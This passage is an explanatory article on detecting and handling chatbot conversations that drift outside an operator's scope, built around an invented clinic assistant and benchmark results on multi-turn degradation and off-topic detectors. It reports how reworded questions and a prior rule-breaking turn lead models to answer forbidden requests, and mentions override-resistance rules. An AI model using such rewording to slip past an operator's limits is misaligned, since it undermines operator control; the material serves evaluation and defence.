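# Steering conversational AI back to familiar ground when dialogues drift into unfamiliar domains

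## What it means for a conversation to leave familiar ground

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Recent ones run on a large language model, a neural network that learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. The operator is the organisation that puts the model into a product, usually with particular jobs in mind. Familiar ground consists of the subjects and ways of talking that the operator permits and that testing has shown the system handles well. Drift is the movement of a conversation away from familiar ground, through a change in subject or way of talking. It can happen within a few messages, because users don't keep to what the operator planned or what the model does well. Steering is what the operator does to notice drift and bring the conversation back, or to pass it on to someone better placed to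 help.

In an invented example that later sections return to, a clinic has instructed its chat assistant to book, move and cancel appointments and to help patients prepare for them. One evening a patient books a blood test for Thursday and asks where to park. The assistant handles both requests well. Then she asks whether she should skip her blood thinner on the morning of the test. At 2 a.m. she reopens the chat and writes that she can't sleep, that the result won't change anything, and that she no longer sees the point of going on.

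Most people would agree that by the end of this conversation, the assistant should not have been handling it alone. It is harder to say at which message the conversation left familiar ground, because it crossed three boundaries at different points.

### Three boundaries

The operator's scope is what the operator has said the system is for. People write it down and can change it by editing a sentence. Requests within it are in-scope, and the rest are out-of-scope.

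Nobody decides the limits of the model's competence, so the operator has to test where its answers are right. A weak area is a subject or manner of conversation in which the system's answers are often wrong or harmful. Weak areas can fall inside the scope as well as outside it.

Familiar ground also includes the system's usual character and the register that goes with it. Register is the manner of a conversation, such as technical help, emotional confiding, role-play or mystical talk. The clinic's assistant talks like a good receptionist, and the clinic tested it on conversations in that register.

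A conversation can cross any one of these boundaries without crossing the other two. If the patient asks for a recipe in grams instead of ounces, she has left the scope, but the answer will be right and the tone will not change. Her question about the blood thinner sounds like her other questions, and it is in scope because the clinic's phrase "help patients prepare" covers it, even though the clinic was thinking of parking and fasting. If the model gets questions about medicines before procedures wrong fairly often, that question crosses only the boundary of competence. Only the register would change if she wrote, "Cancel Thursday, and everything after it. I won't be needing them." Cancelling is in scope and the system does it without error, but an assistant that handles only the task would miss the sign that she may be in distress.

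Scope and competence together give four cases.

| | Strong: answers usually right | Weak: answers often wrong or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | Moving Thursday's blood test to Friday | Whether to skip a blood thinner before the test |
| **Out of scope** | Converting a recipe from ounces to grams | Despair at 2 a.m. |

The dangerous cell is the one where a request is in scope but the assistant is weak. A scope check correctly lets the blood thinner question through, because the question is in scope. The patient has good reason to trust the reply, since her own clinic put the assistant there to answer such questions. If the reply is wrong, nothing in the log marks the error, and the operator sees an expected kind of request and a fluent, polite answer. The message at 2 a.m. is graver, because a bad reply to it could lead to a death. But the clinic can at least recognise that message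 as foreign to an appointment desk and write a rule for it, whereas it would not think to write one for a question it believes the assistant already handles.

The table leaves out register, and the cancellation message shows why that is a problem. The message's subject puts it in the top left-hand cell, the safest of the four.

### What the model receives at each turn

Each time the patient writes, the operator's software sends the model one long text containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) followed by every message and reply so far. The model itself keeps no impression of her between messages. It breaks the text into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Some products also supply stored notes about the user. Others automatically summarise the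 older part of a long conversation to free up space, a technique that Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, discusses in Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*. The model then works from the summary, which may omit or distort parts of the original.

The system prompt is part of the model's input, not a hard limit on the conversation, and its share of that input shrinks as the conversation grows. A 200-word prompt is nearly all of the text when the patient says hello, and about 3% of it after 6,000 words of conversation.

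The model's own replies are also part of the input, and they can help or hurt its later answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations with five models, replaced every reply before the last with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, 303 of the 595 conversations that had originally failed now succeeded, while 195 of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded now failed.

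Its receptionist's manner comes partly from the system prompt and partly from training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast range of texts, so it learns to continue the speech of almost any character. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make a helpful assistant the default character. They may fine-tune the model on selected conversations, train it on scores that reflect human preferences, and train it against a written description of how it should behave. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training moves a model towards the assistant character but ties it there only loosely.

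Lu and colleagues reached that conclusion by studying activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally while it produces each word. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how close their activations were to those of the default assistant. The same texts produced a nearly identical pattern in the version of Gemma from before post-training, which suggests that the range of characters already existed and that post-training only selects a place within it. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may stay in character better. Still, emotionally charged conversations tended to move the models' activations away from the default, which is a reason to treat register as a separate boundary.

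### Why length matters

Developers mostly evaluate models on single, complete requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when the same request arrives in pieces. In one problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

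Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions into pieces and gave them to models over several messages. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. The team ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance fell by 39% when the pieces came in separate messages. When the team put all the reworded pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so most of the drop came from spreading the instruction across messages rather than from rewording it.

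Most of that loss was in consistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess at details the user had not yet given, offer a complete answer too early, and then build on their own guess, and two messages were enough to cause this.

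Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a re-test by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 tasks from the same benchmark and ran them on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Mean accuracy was 91.73% when the task came in one message and 55.43% when it came over several. A few small models pull that average down, but the recent ones also lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 94.39% to 42.06% on database queries, though only from 97% to 88% on code.

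A drop like this could come from scattering the information or from having a longer conversation, and Chen and colleagues partly separated these causes. They inserted two messages in which the user clarified a requirement without changing the task, and accuracy fell by a further 4.43 points. On four models, they repeated the insertion up to four times, and the loss grew to 8.13 points. When the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it, four times, the loss was 20.77 points. This suggests that a patient who considers moving her appointment from Thursday to Friday, then to Monday, and then decides to keep Thursday is more likely to end up with the wrong day, even though her request hasn't changed.

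Researchers disagree about what fails. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models lose no capability and fail because of a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it. Training results fit that view fairly well. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on split tasks after training that drew on its own answers to the unsplit ones. So the drop is not a fixed property of language models, though an operator who buys a model off the shelf depends on what its developer has done to reduce it.

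All of these experiments use simulated users and tasks with answers that a program can score, and none involves a patient in despair. The evidence on whether safe behaviour also weakens as conversations get longer is less firm. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Straight Arrow that "safety mechanisms tend to work less and less the longer the conversation is". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for risk that emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues, which suggests that judging each message by itself had not been enough.

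Long conversations are also less common than these worries might imply. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of two turns per conversation in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of chat logs, and eight in its own newer collection. A clinic could run its assistant for weeks and see few conversations like the one above, so it could easily launch the assistant without having tested for them.

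### Changing the subject

A conversation leaves familiar ground when it moves to something the system doesn't handle well. Changes of topic are a different matter, and *Beyond Continuity* (2026), which tests whether models notice sudden ones, treats them as a routine part of real conversation. The usual test for a topic shift compares the newest message with the ones before it, so it doesn't measure whether the system can handle the new message. A patient who goes from booking to parking to opening hours has changed topic twice but is still on familiar ground. The conversation leaves familiar ground if a patient asks "should I fast?" and then "should I skip my blood thinner?", even though the topic has barely changed.

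Switching subjects can reduce accuracy, even when the model handles both subjects well. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task switches, many of which made performance significantly worse. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which a simulated user reveals details late, revises them and moves on to a related task, each of these twice. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, and from 86% to 80% on software engineering. Those figures combine the effects of all three kinds of change, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from switching. They give operators a reason to test what happens after a switch, but not to hold users to one subject.

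How much a user can change topic without drifting depends on the product. The clinic assistant's familiar ground is limited to what a reception desk handles. A general-purpose assistant's is much wider, so asking it for a recipe would not count as drift. People do bring it a wide range of topics. The conversations in ThoughtTrace cover seven broad categories and 36 subtopics, with no category dominating, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds use broadening from productivity tasks towards conversational, reflective and personal topics.

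However, when an operator offers a system for nearly everything, almost all of the bottom row of the table moves up. The blood thinner question and the message at 2 a.m. are both in scope for a general-purpose assistant. If the model is weak on them, both are in the dangerous cell, and there is no list of permitted subjects to catch them.

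## Drawing the boundary before deployment

Before launch, the operator has to turn a general idea of what the assistant is for into instructions for the model and tests for the assistant to pass. The clinic's first attempt might be four sentences long:

> You are the clinic's appointment assistant. Book, move and cancel appointments, and help patients prepare for them. Do not give medical advice. If a patient asks for anything else, reply that you can only help with appointments.

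Most messages to an appointment desk fit this statement well enough. Two that don't are "Should I skip my blood thinner on the morning of the test?" and "I've had chest pain since lunch. When is your next free slot?" The first is both a question about preparing for an appointment and a request for medical advice, and the statement gives neither rule priority. The second asks for an appointment, which is what the assistant is there to book, so an assistant that followed the statement literally would offer the patient a slot when she may need an ambulance.

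### Writing the scope

Drawing the boundary starts with a list of tasks. "Help patients prepare" covers several: telling them where to park, what to bring, whether to fast, and which medicines to stop. Writing these out helps the clinic see that advice about medicines is very different from directions to the car park. The receptionists are the best source for this list because they know what patients ask when they phone.

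Next, the clinic sorts the requests it expects into those the assistant should handle, those it should decline, and those it should refer to someone who can deal with them.

| | Examples | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | Booking, moving and cancelling; parking; what to bring; fasting, as printed on the clinic's sheet for that test | Handles the request |
| **Forbidden** | Another person's appointments; help with homework | Declines |
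| **Refer onward** | Stopping a medicine; new symptoms; signs of despair | Gives no medical answer and names who can help |

The last row is easy to leave out. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 imaginary single-purpose assistants, one of which, MediScheduler, does almost the same job as the clinic's. Its prompt forbids medical advice and requires the assistant to answer every restricted request with a fixed sentence saying it can only help with appointments. But in one of the prompt's examples, a patient asks whether to take antibiotics, and the assistant refers her to her healthcare provider and offers to book a visit. The example reply is better than the fixed sentence, but it breaks the rule, and the prompt doesn't specify which the model should follow.

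The prompt for MediScheduler, an appointment assistant, includes an instruction to direct emergencies to the local emergency number, but none for users who express despair. The prompt for MindEase, a wellbeing assistant from the same set, includes an example reply that refers a user who feels that life isn't worth it to a crisis line. MediScheduler's prompt needs a similar example, because a patient in despair at 2 a.m. may write to whichever assistant is already open on her phone.

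The third step is to test the assistant on every task in the allowed row. For each task, the clinic writes questions the way patients would ask them, runs them through the finished assistant, and has someone who knows the right answers mark the replies. A receptionist can mark the answers on parking but perhaps not those on fasting, and a clinic that overlooks this will draw the boundary in the wrong place. A perfect score on a small test can also be misleading. If the assistant gets all of 50 fasting questions right, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 questions without an error. Tasks that fail move to the bottom row, even if the clinic wanted to automate them.

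Then the clinic collects near-boundary cases, which are requests that two sensible people might sort differently or that belong in two rows. The second kind is common. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the organisation's rules. The chatbots were about three times as likely to get these wrong as the rest. A patient who writes "Move my test to Friday, and do I take my blood thinner that morning?" has made one allowed request and one that the assistant should refer onward, so it would be a mistake to refuse the whole message or to answer all of it.

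For such cases, Liu and colleagues write down in advance what a reply must include and what it must avoid. In the clinic's example, the reply must include the new appointment and the nurse's number, and avoid any advice about the medicine. This is more work than marking each request "accept" or "refuse", but it makes the clinic decide how to reply before a patient asks. The cancellation message from someone who "won't be needing" her appointments also belongs in this collection, since only its wording puts it near the boundary.

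The last step is to choose fallback replies for requests the assistant won't handle. The clinic needs at least two, because the same reply won't suit both a homework question and a report of chest pain. One should briefly decline and offer help with appointments. The other, for requests in the refer-onward row, should give names, numbers and opening hours.

Lei and colleagues split their system prompts at the headings into eight parts and added them one at a time, which gives some idea of how much the parts of a scope statement contribute. With only the opening, the role and the list of allowed tasks, Llama 3.3 70B refused 19.62% of plainly off-topic questions. Adding the forbidden list raised that to 32.55%, rules for resisting attempts to override the instructions raised it to 73.45%, and the fallback reply raised it to 84.64%. Worked examples and a closing summary then lowered it to 70.69%.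 Because they always added the parts in the same order, the experiment can't show what each would do by itself, but a list of allowed tasks was clearly not enough for this model.

Adding the fallback reply also made all five models in the experiment accept fewer in-scope questions, with drops of 0.85 to 7.21 percentage points. An operator that adds a fallback should therefore rerun its in-scope questions and count how many the assistant now wrongly rejects.

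A boundary's wording may matter less than what it covers. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave AI agents that run security tests the same limits in two forms, a terse casual message and a formal brief with numbered sections, and found no significant difference in how often the agents broke them. Those agents were not talking to patients, so this is only weak evidence for a chat assistant. Still, the clinic probably gains more by adding the missing rule about chest pain than by rewording its existing four sentences.

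### Testing whether the model keeps to the scope

OffTopicEval, which first appeared in September 2025, is the most direct test of whether a model respects a scope statement. Lei and colleagues had each model play all 21 assistants, which include a banking helper, a travel planner and a language tutor. Each assistant received three kinds of question:

- 50 in-scope questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and which the team kept only if three annotators all agreed that they were in scope;
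- 3,351 direct out-of-scope questions, the same for every assistant, from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from astronomy to law;
- versions of those 3,351 questions reworded to look in-scope for that assistant.

The score combines the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts, *A*, with its average refusal rate on the two out-of-scope sets, *R*. It is their harmonic mean:

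score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of in-scope questions (*A*). It refused 69.73% of the direct out-of-scope questions and 4.21% of the reworded ones, which average to an *R* of 36.97. The score is the harmonic mean of *A* and *R*, 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97), or 53.93. An ordinary average would have given 68.3. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. An assistant that answers everything or refuses everything gets 0 rather than 50.

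| Model | In-scope accepted (%) | Direct out-of-scope refused (%) | Reworded out-of-scope refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
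| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |

These are English results for models from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The best closed models (those with private weights) already did far better than the open ones, so the "Almost Always!" in the paper's title was too broad for them. Lei and colleagues still call a high score "necessary but not sufficient", because with further effort they got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a coding question that the models' instructions ruled out.

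An operator choosing a model should look at the three rates rather than the score. Qwen-3 235B and GPT-4o mini score less than a point apart, but they would fail the clinic in opposite ways. Qwen would serve nearly every patient but also answer most of the reworded questions, while GPT-4o mini would turn away about one in three patients with an ordinary request.

The published figures also don't carry over well to a particular product. Llama 3.3 70B refused an average of 69.73% of direct questions across the 21 assistants, but 99.60% as the human resources assistant. Results also vary with the language and the exact version of the model. Mistral's 24B model accepted 73.14% of in-scope questions in English and only 48.95% in Hindi. Lei and colleagues compared seven Qwen-3 models with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking, the score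 fell for five models, from 71.61 to 34.17 for the 32B model, and they conclude that reasoning makes models easier to persuade. But it rose for the other two, from 65.10 to 88.64 for the 30B model. The developer had released those two as separate thinking and non-thinking models, while the other five each had a thinking mode that users could switch on, so the training may matter more here than the reasoning.

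### After one mistake

Most of OffTopicEval tests single questions, but Lei and colleagues also ran a short conversation in which five open models each played the human resources assistant. They first asked a reworded out-of-scope question that the model had previously accepted, then another out-of-scope question. In these conversations, Llama 3.3 70B refused 52.99% of the direct questions, down from 99.60% when they were asked alone. Phi-4's rate fell from 87.55% to 58.67%, and Qwen-3 30B's from 99.90% to 80.64%.

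Gemma's and Mistral's refusal rates hardly changed on direct questions, and Gemma's rose slightly. But all five models refused fewer reworded questions after the first mistake, and Mistral's refusal rate fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. One likely reason is that the model's input now contains an example of the assistant breaking its own rules.

Some of the drop may come from having had any earlier exchange. In a separate experiment with the banking assistant, Lei and colleagues put in-scope questions before the out-of-scope one. Most models still refused direct out-of-scope questions less often, though only about 3–6% of answers flipped for Gemma and Mistral, and Qwen-3's refusal rate stayed near 99%. Subtracting one effect from the other would be misleading because the two experiments used different assistants. Both suggest that the clinic should test its boundary in the middle of conversations,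 including some in which the assistant has already answered an out-of-scope question. After converting a recipe for a patient, the assistant may be more likely to answer her next out-of-scope question, which could be about her tablets.

### Newer models

The closest evidence on models from 2026 comes from a different test, COPAL. Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional organisations with 882 rules in total, and wrote 900 requests to which at least two of those rules apply. A reply counts as an error if it omits something required or includes something forbidden. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made errors on 33.1% of the requests on average.

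For five of the models, Liu and colleagues also split the requests so that each part involved only one rule. Error rates ranged from 2.42% to 4.15% on the parts and from 15.89% to 49.33% on the combined requests. The combined requests were longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the shortest quarter of them produced about as many errors as the longest quarter.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate, 15.89%. It did worst, at 21.98%, when the rules required it to stop its usual procedure and send the user elsewhere, as in the clinic's refer-onward row. The organisations were invented and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the replies, so these rates are not forecasts for a real clinic. But when the team tried 30 such requests on each of three real municipal chatbots, 44 of the 90 replies were wrong. Recent models seem to follow a single rule well, so an operator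 that tests its rules one at a time will overestimate how well its chatbot performs.

### Should the assistant refuse every off-topic question?

OffTopicEval counts any answer to an out-of-scope question as a failure, even if the answer is correct and harmless. Lei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model that can't recognise an obviously off-topic question can't be trusted with subtler rules, and that an assistant has already lost control when it answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one.

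The two-turn results give this some support, at least for the models whose later refusals collapsed. Claude 3.5 Haiku fits less well, because it refused only 7.90% of the direct questions but 77.96% of the reworded ones, which should have been harder to recognise. A general inability to refuse therefore doesn't explain why it answered the direct questions.

The argument also depends on what the operator asked for. If a bank has told its assistant to discuss only banking, an answer about astronomy breaks its instructions. The bank has good reasons for the rule, because it pays for every reply and customers may treat the assistant's answers as official statements from the bank. A museum guide or language tutor that refused every stray question would be tiresome to use, and its operator might reasonably want it to answer. That operator should write this permission into the scope and relabel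 the test questions to match, because the published score would penalise the assistant for answers the operator allows.

The clinic is better off being strict, even about recipes. A rule that allows "harmless extras" leaves the model to decide what is harmless, and the clinic has least reason to trust its judgement on medical subjects. Converting ounces to grams is safe. If the patient then asks whether she can use grapefruit instead of orange, the question still looks like one about cooking, but grapefruit interacts with several common medicines.

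### Measuring scope and measuring competence

OffTopicEval's in-scope questions come with an answer key, but the score doesn't use it. A model gets full credit for accepting a question, whether its answer is right or wrong. For the out-of-scope questions, Lei and colleagues checked the accuracy of five models, which answered between 80.8% and 85.3% of the original exam questions correctly. The benchmark therefore counts out-of-scope answers as failures even though they are usually correct, and it would count a wrong in-scope answer, such as one about fasting before a blood test, as a success. This is a reasonable way to measure scope, which is all the score is meant to measure. But Lei and colleagues call the score "operational safety", which an operator could easily read as covering accuracy too.

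OffTopicEval illustrates what can go wrong with the case in which Air Canada had to honour an offer its chatbot had made. The chatbot had misstated the airline's rules on bereavement fares to a customer who had asked about them. Because the question was in scope, a perfect score on OffTopicEval would not have prevented the error.

Requiring the three annotators to agree also removes the hardest cases. If they had disagreed about whether the blood thinner question was in scope, the team would have replaced it. The clinic therefore needs two sets of questions of its own. Receptionists can label the first, which tests what the assistant accepts, declines and refers onward. A clinician has to mark the second, which measures the share of accepted questions that the assistant answers wrongly.

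## Detecting drift from the text of the conversation

Once the assistant is live, it replies to patients before anyone at the clinic has read their questions. To notice drift in time, the clinic needs a detector, meaning any component that outputs a score or a yes/no for drift. The simplest detectors use only the text of the patient's message, the scope statement and sometimes the earlier turns. They differ mainly in what they compare the message with, which determines what drift they miss.

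Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of out-of-scope messages it flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are out of scope. A detector that flags every message has perfect recall but is useless, so neither number means much by itself.

### Sorting messages by intent

Before large language models, most task-based assistants used an intent classifier, a program that assigns each message to one action from a fixed list. Some still do. In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Focused Conversational Assistants*, Dhavalikar and Vijayan (2025) run one before a language model to decide which component should answer.

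The clinic's list might contain "book", "move", "cancel" and "parking". The classifier gives each intent a probability, and the four probabilities add up to 1. "Can I come on Friday instead?" might get 0.95 for "move". "How many grams is 8 ounces?" fits nothing on the list, so with luck the classifier spreads the probability across all four and gives none more than 0.4. The clinic sets a threshold, say 0.7, and treats a message as out-of-scope if no intent reaches it.

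An unfamiliar message can still get a high confidence score. "Cancel my gym membership" might get 0.9 because it looks so much like the cancellation requests the system does handle.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested how well classifiers recognize queries that fit none of the intents they were trained on. Its dataset, CLINC150, contains 22,500 short queries covering 150 intents, from bank transfers to travel tips, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing". BERT, then a leading language model for classification, used a confidence threshold to flag out-of-scope queries. It classified 96.2% of the in-scope queries correctly but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones.

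Larson and colleagues also tried adding "out of scope" as a 151st intent with its own training examples. BERT detected 40.3% of out-of-scope queries when trained on 100 of these examples and 59.2% when trained on 250, and no classifier they tested got above 66%. More examples would probably have helped, but they were hard to collect because about three in ten of the queries crowd workers wrote as out of scope were actually in scope.

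Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, ran the same test on two newer models. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had trained on the dataset, caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope queries. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", caught 85.6%. But the published scores imply that Haiku also raised more false alarms, roughly 160 on the 4,500 in-scope queries compared with 10 for RoBERTa (a precision of about 84% compared with 98%). Haiku was also slower, taking a median of 981 milliseconds per message compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa.

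An operator can combine the two kinds of model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a small classifier for messages that resemble its training examples and send the rest to Llama 3.1 8B, which picks one of the three most likely intents or "out of scope". On messages from a deployed booking system, this combination scored about as well overall as sending everything to Llama.

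Real messages were much harder in the same experiment. When every message went to Llama, training it for the task raised its recall on out-of-scope messages from 40.3% to 69.8%, but precision stayed at about 51%, so about half of the messages it flagged were actually in scope.

### Measuring distance from known examples

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The clinic can store the embeddings of a few hundred in-scope questions and check how close each new message comes to the nearest one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and depends only on the angle between two arrows:

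similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, drawn as arrows, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the stored question "Should I fast before my blood test?" has the embedding (4, 3). A patient's question about skipping her blood thinner before the test has the embedding (3, 4), and one about converting ounces of flour to grams has (4, −3). All three arrows have length 5.

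- Blood thinner: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Flour: (4 × 4 + 3 × −3) / (5 × 5) = 7/25 = 0.28

With a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags the question about flour but misses the more dangerous one about the blood thinner. It measured similarity correctly, but the blood thinner question had the higher similarity score.

Out-of-scope questions can go undetected when they share a subject with the task. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that books flights and has just confirmed one to Miami. If the user then asks for a good book to read, the change is obvious, but a question about the best beaches near Miami is much closer to the conversation, though just as far outside the assistant's job. Sreedhar and colleagues found that off-topic messages written by people were closer to the preceding turns than those written by GPT-4.

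### Training a detector on invented messages

A new product has no real conversations for training a detector. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, a project at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) used GPT-4o to generate the training data instead. They had it write system prompts for many imaginary assistants, with on-topic and off-topic messages for each, which produced more than 2 million pairs of prompts and messages. They then trained a small model on a sample of these pairs to recognise whether a message fits its system prompt.

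The detector's input includes the system prompt, so the same detector can serve a new assistant without retraining. An intent classifier can't do this because it has no labels for intents outside its training set. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the CLINC150 intents, it scored 0% on the other half.

Chua and colleagues compared several detectors on 17,201 synthetic pairs that they had kept out of training:

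| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between message and system prompt | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Nearest match among six stored examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Small model trained on synthetic pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini asked to judge, without training | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The trained model's scores are nearly perfect, but GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the test data. Results were similar on messages from other language models, but they don't show how well the detector would work on messages written by people.

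Sreedhar and colleagues tested that difference on chat models that had to decline off-topic messages during a conversation. They trained a 43-billion-parameter model on synthetic dialogues, and it turned away 99.2% of the off-topic messages that GPT-4 wrote. Then two experts wrote 100 off-topic messages for 20 banking conversations, and the same model turned away 74.7%. GPT-4 Turbo, without the special training, fell from 74.0% to 52.5%. The synthetic messages were easier because most of them changed the subject entirely, such as by asking a bank's assistant about the history of the Federal Reserve.

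In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of JPMorgan Chase tried to make synthetic messages more realistic. They had one language model write off-topic queries for a cash management chatbot and another guess which of two queries was invented. They used the second model's reasons to improve the first model's instructions, then repeated the cycle. Finally, they trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 250 real queries and 250 invented ones.

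The test set contained 200 real queries, of which human annotators marked 46 as off-topic. The trained Gemma reached a macro F1 of 0.66. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the on-topic and off-topic queries. The same model trained on queries from a single round of writing got 0.45, so the extra rounds helped. GPT-5.2, with a prompt written by another language model, also got 0.45.

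A detector that never flagged a query as off-topic would have been right on 154 of the 200 queries, or 77%, with a macro F1 of about 0.44. That is more accurate than the trained Gemma, which was right on 76%, and GPT-5.2, which was right on 72%. Forty-six off-topic queries from one bank are too few to rank methods with much confidence, but the result is far below 0.99. The clinic should treat a detector trained on invented messages as a starting point and have receptionists label real messages as soon as patients start writing.

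### Asking a large model to judge

A judge is a language model that reads the scope statement and a message and gives a verdict. Its prompt is quick to write. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) lists the parts of its prompts: a description of the task, the possible intents, a definition of "out of scope", the preceding utterances, the output format and the message itself. The clinic could replace the intents with its three rows and have the judge answer "allowed", "forbidden" or "refer onward". If the clinic later realises it forgot chest pain, it can add a sentence to the prompt instead of retraining a classifier.

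Developers also train models specifically for this job. *PAM* (2025) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy together with the content and outputs a decision with its reasoning. The performance of such models depends heavily on the policy. NVIDIA's detector in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) scored an F1 of 1.00 on a language-learning policy and 0.72 on one for a game. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the game score rose to 0.83, but the score on a film policy fell from 0.86 to 0.73. An average score over other policies is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would handle the clinic's policy.

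A judge is also limited by the statement it applies. If that statement is "help patients prepare", the judge will probably allow the blood thinner question. None of these four designs checks whether the assistant's answer would be correct. They can catch a weak area only if the clinic has already found it and added it to the policy or the training examples, which is one reason to look inside the model for other signals.

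### Reading more than the last message

Judging messages one at a time can fail on short replies. Without the earlier messages, "Yes, the second one" could mean an appointment or a tablet.

Messages that are harmless individually can also be concerning together. Suppose a patient cancels Thursday's test, then her check-up in May, and then asks whether her sister could collect her records. A receptionist would handle each request routinely if three different people had phoned, but all three from one person in one evening might be a reason to ask how she is.

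Comparing each message only with the one before it can miss slow drift. In the embedding example, the fasting question and the blood thinner question had a similarity of 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If a conversation takes five steps of that size in the same direction, each step still scores 0.96, but the similarity between the first and last messages is only 0.15. A detector that flags only sudden jumps would miss this change. To catch it, the detector also has to compare messages with something fixed, such as the scope statement or the stored in-scope questions.

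Comparing each message with the previous one raises a false alarm when someone leaves a topic and returns to it. If a patient asks about a recipe and then writes "So is Friday still OK?", both messages differ sharply from the one before, but the second returns to familiar ground.

One remedy is to give the detector the whole conversation. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* reads the written rules and every earlier turn before it labels the last user message "on-topic" or "off-topic". NVIDIA trained it on about 1,000 synthetic conversations of the kind Sreedhar and colleagues developed. But a model that has the full text may still not use it well. Nearly all the chat models that Sreedhar and colleagues tested became easier to lead off topic as conversations grew longer.

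A topic tree organises that text by subject. In the system that Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context-Agent*, each topic has its own tree, and each message with its reply is a point on it. The system stores a short summary and an embedding for every point. When a new message arrives, it takes these steps:

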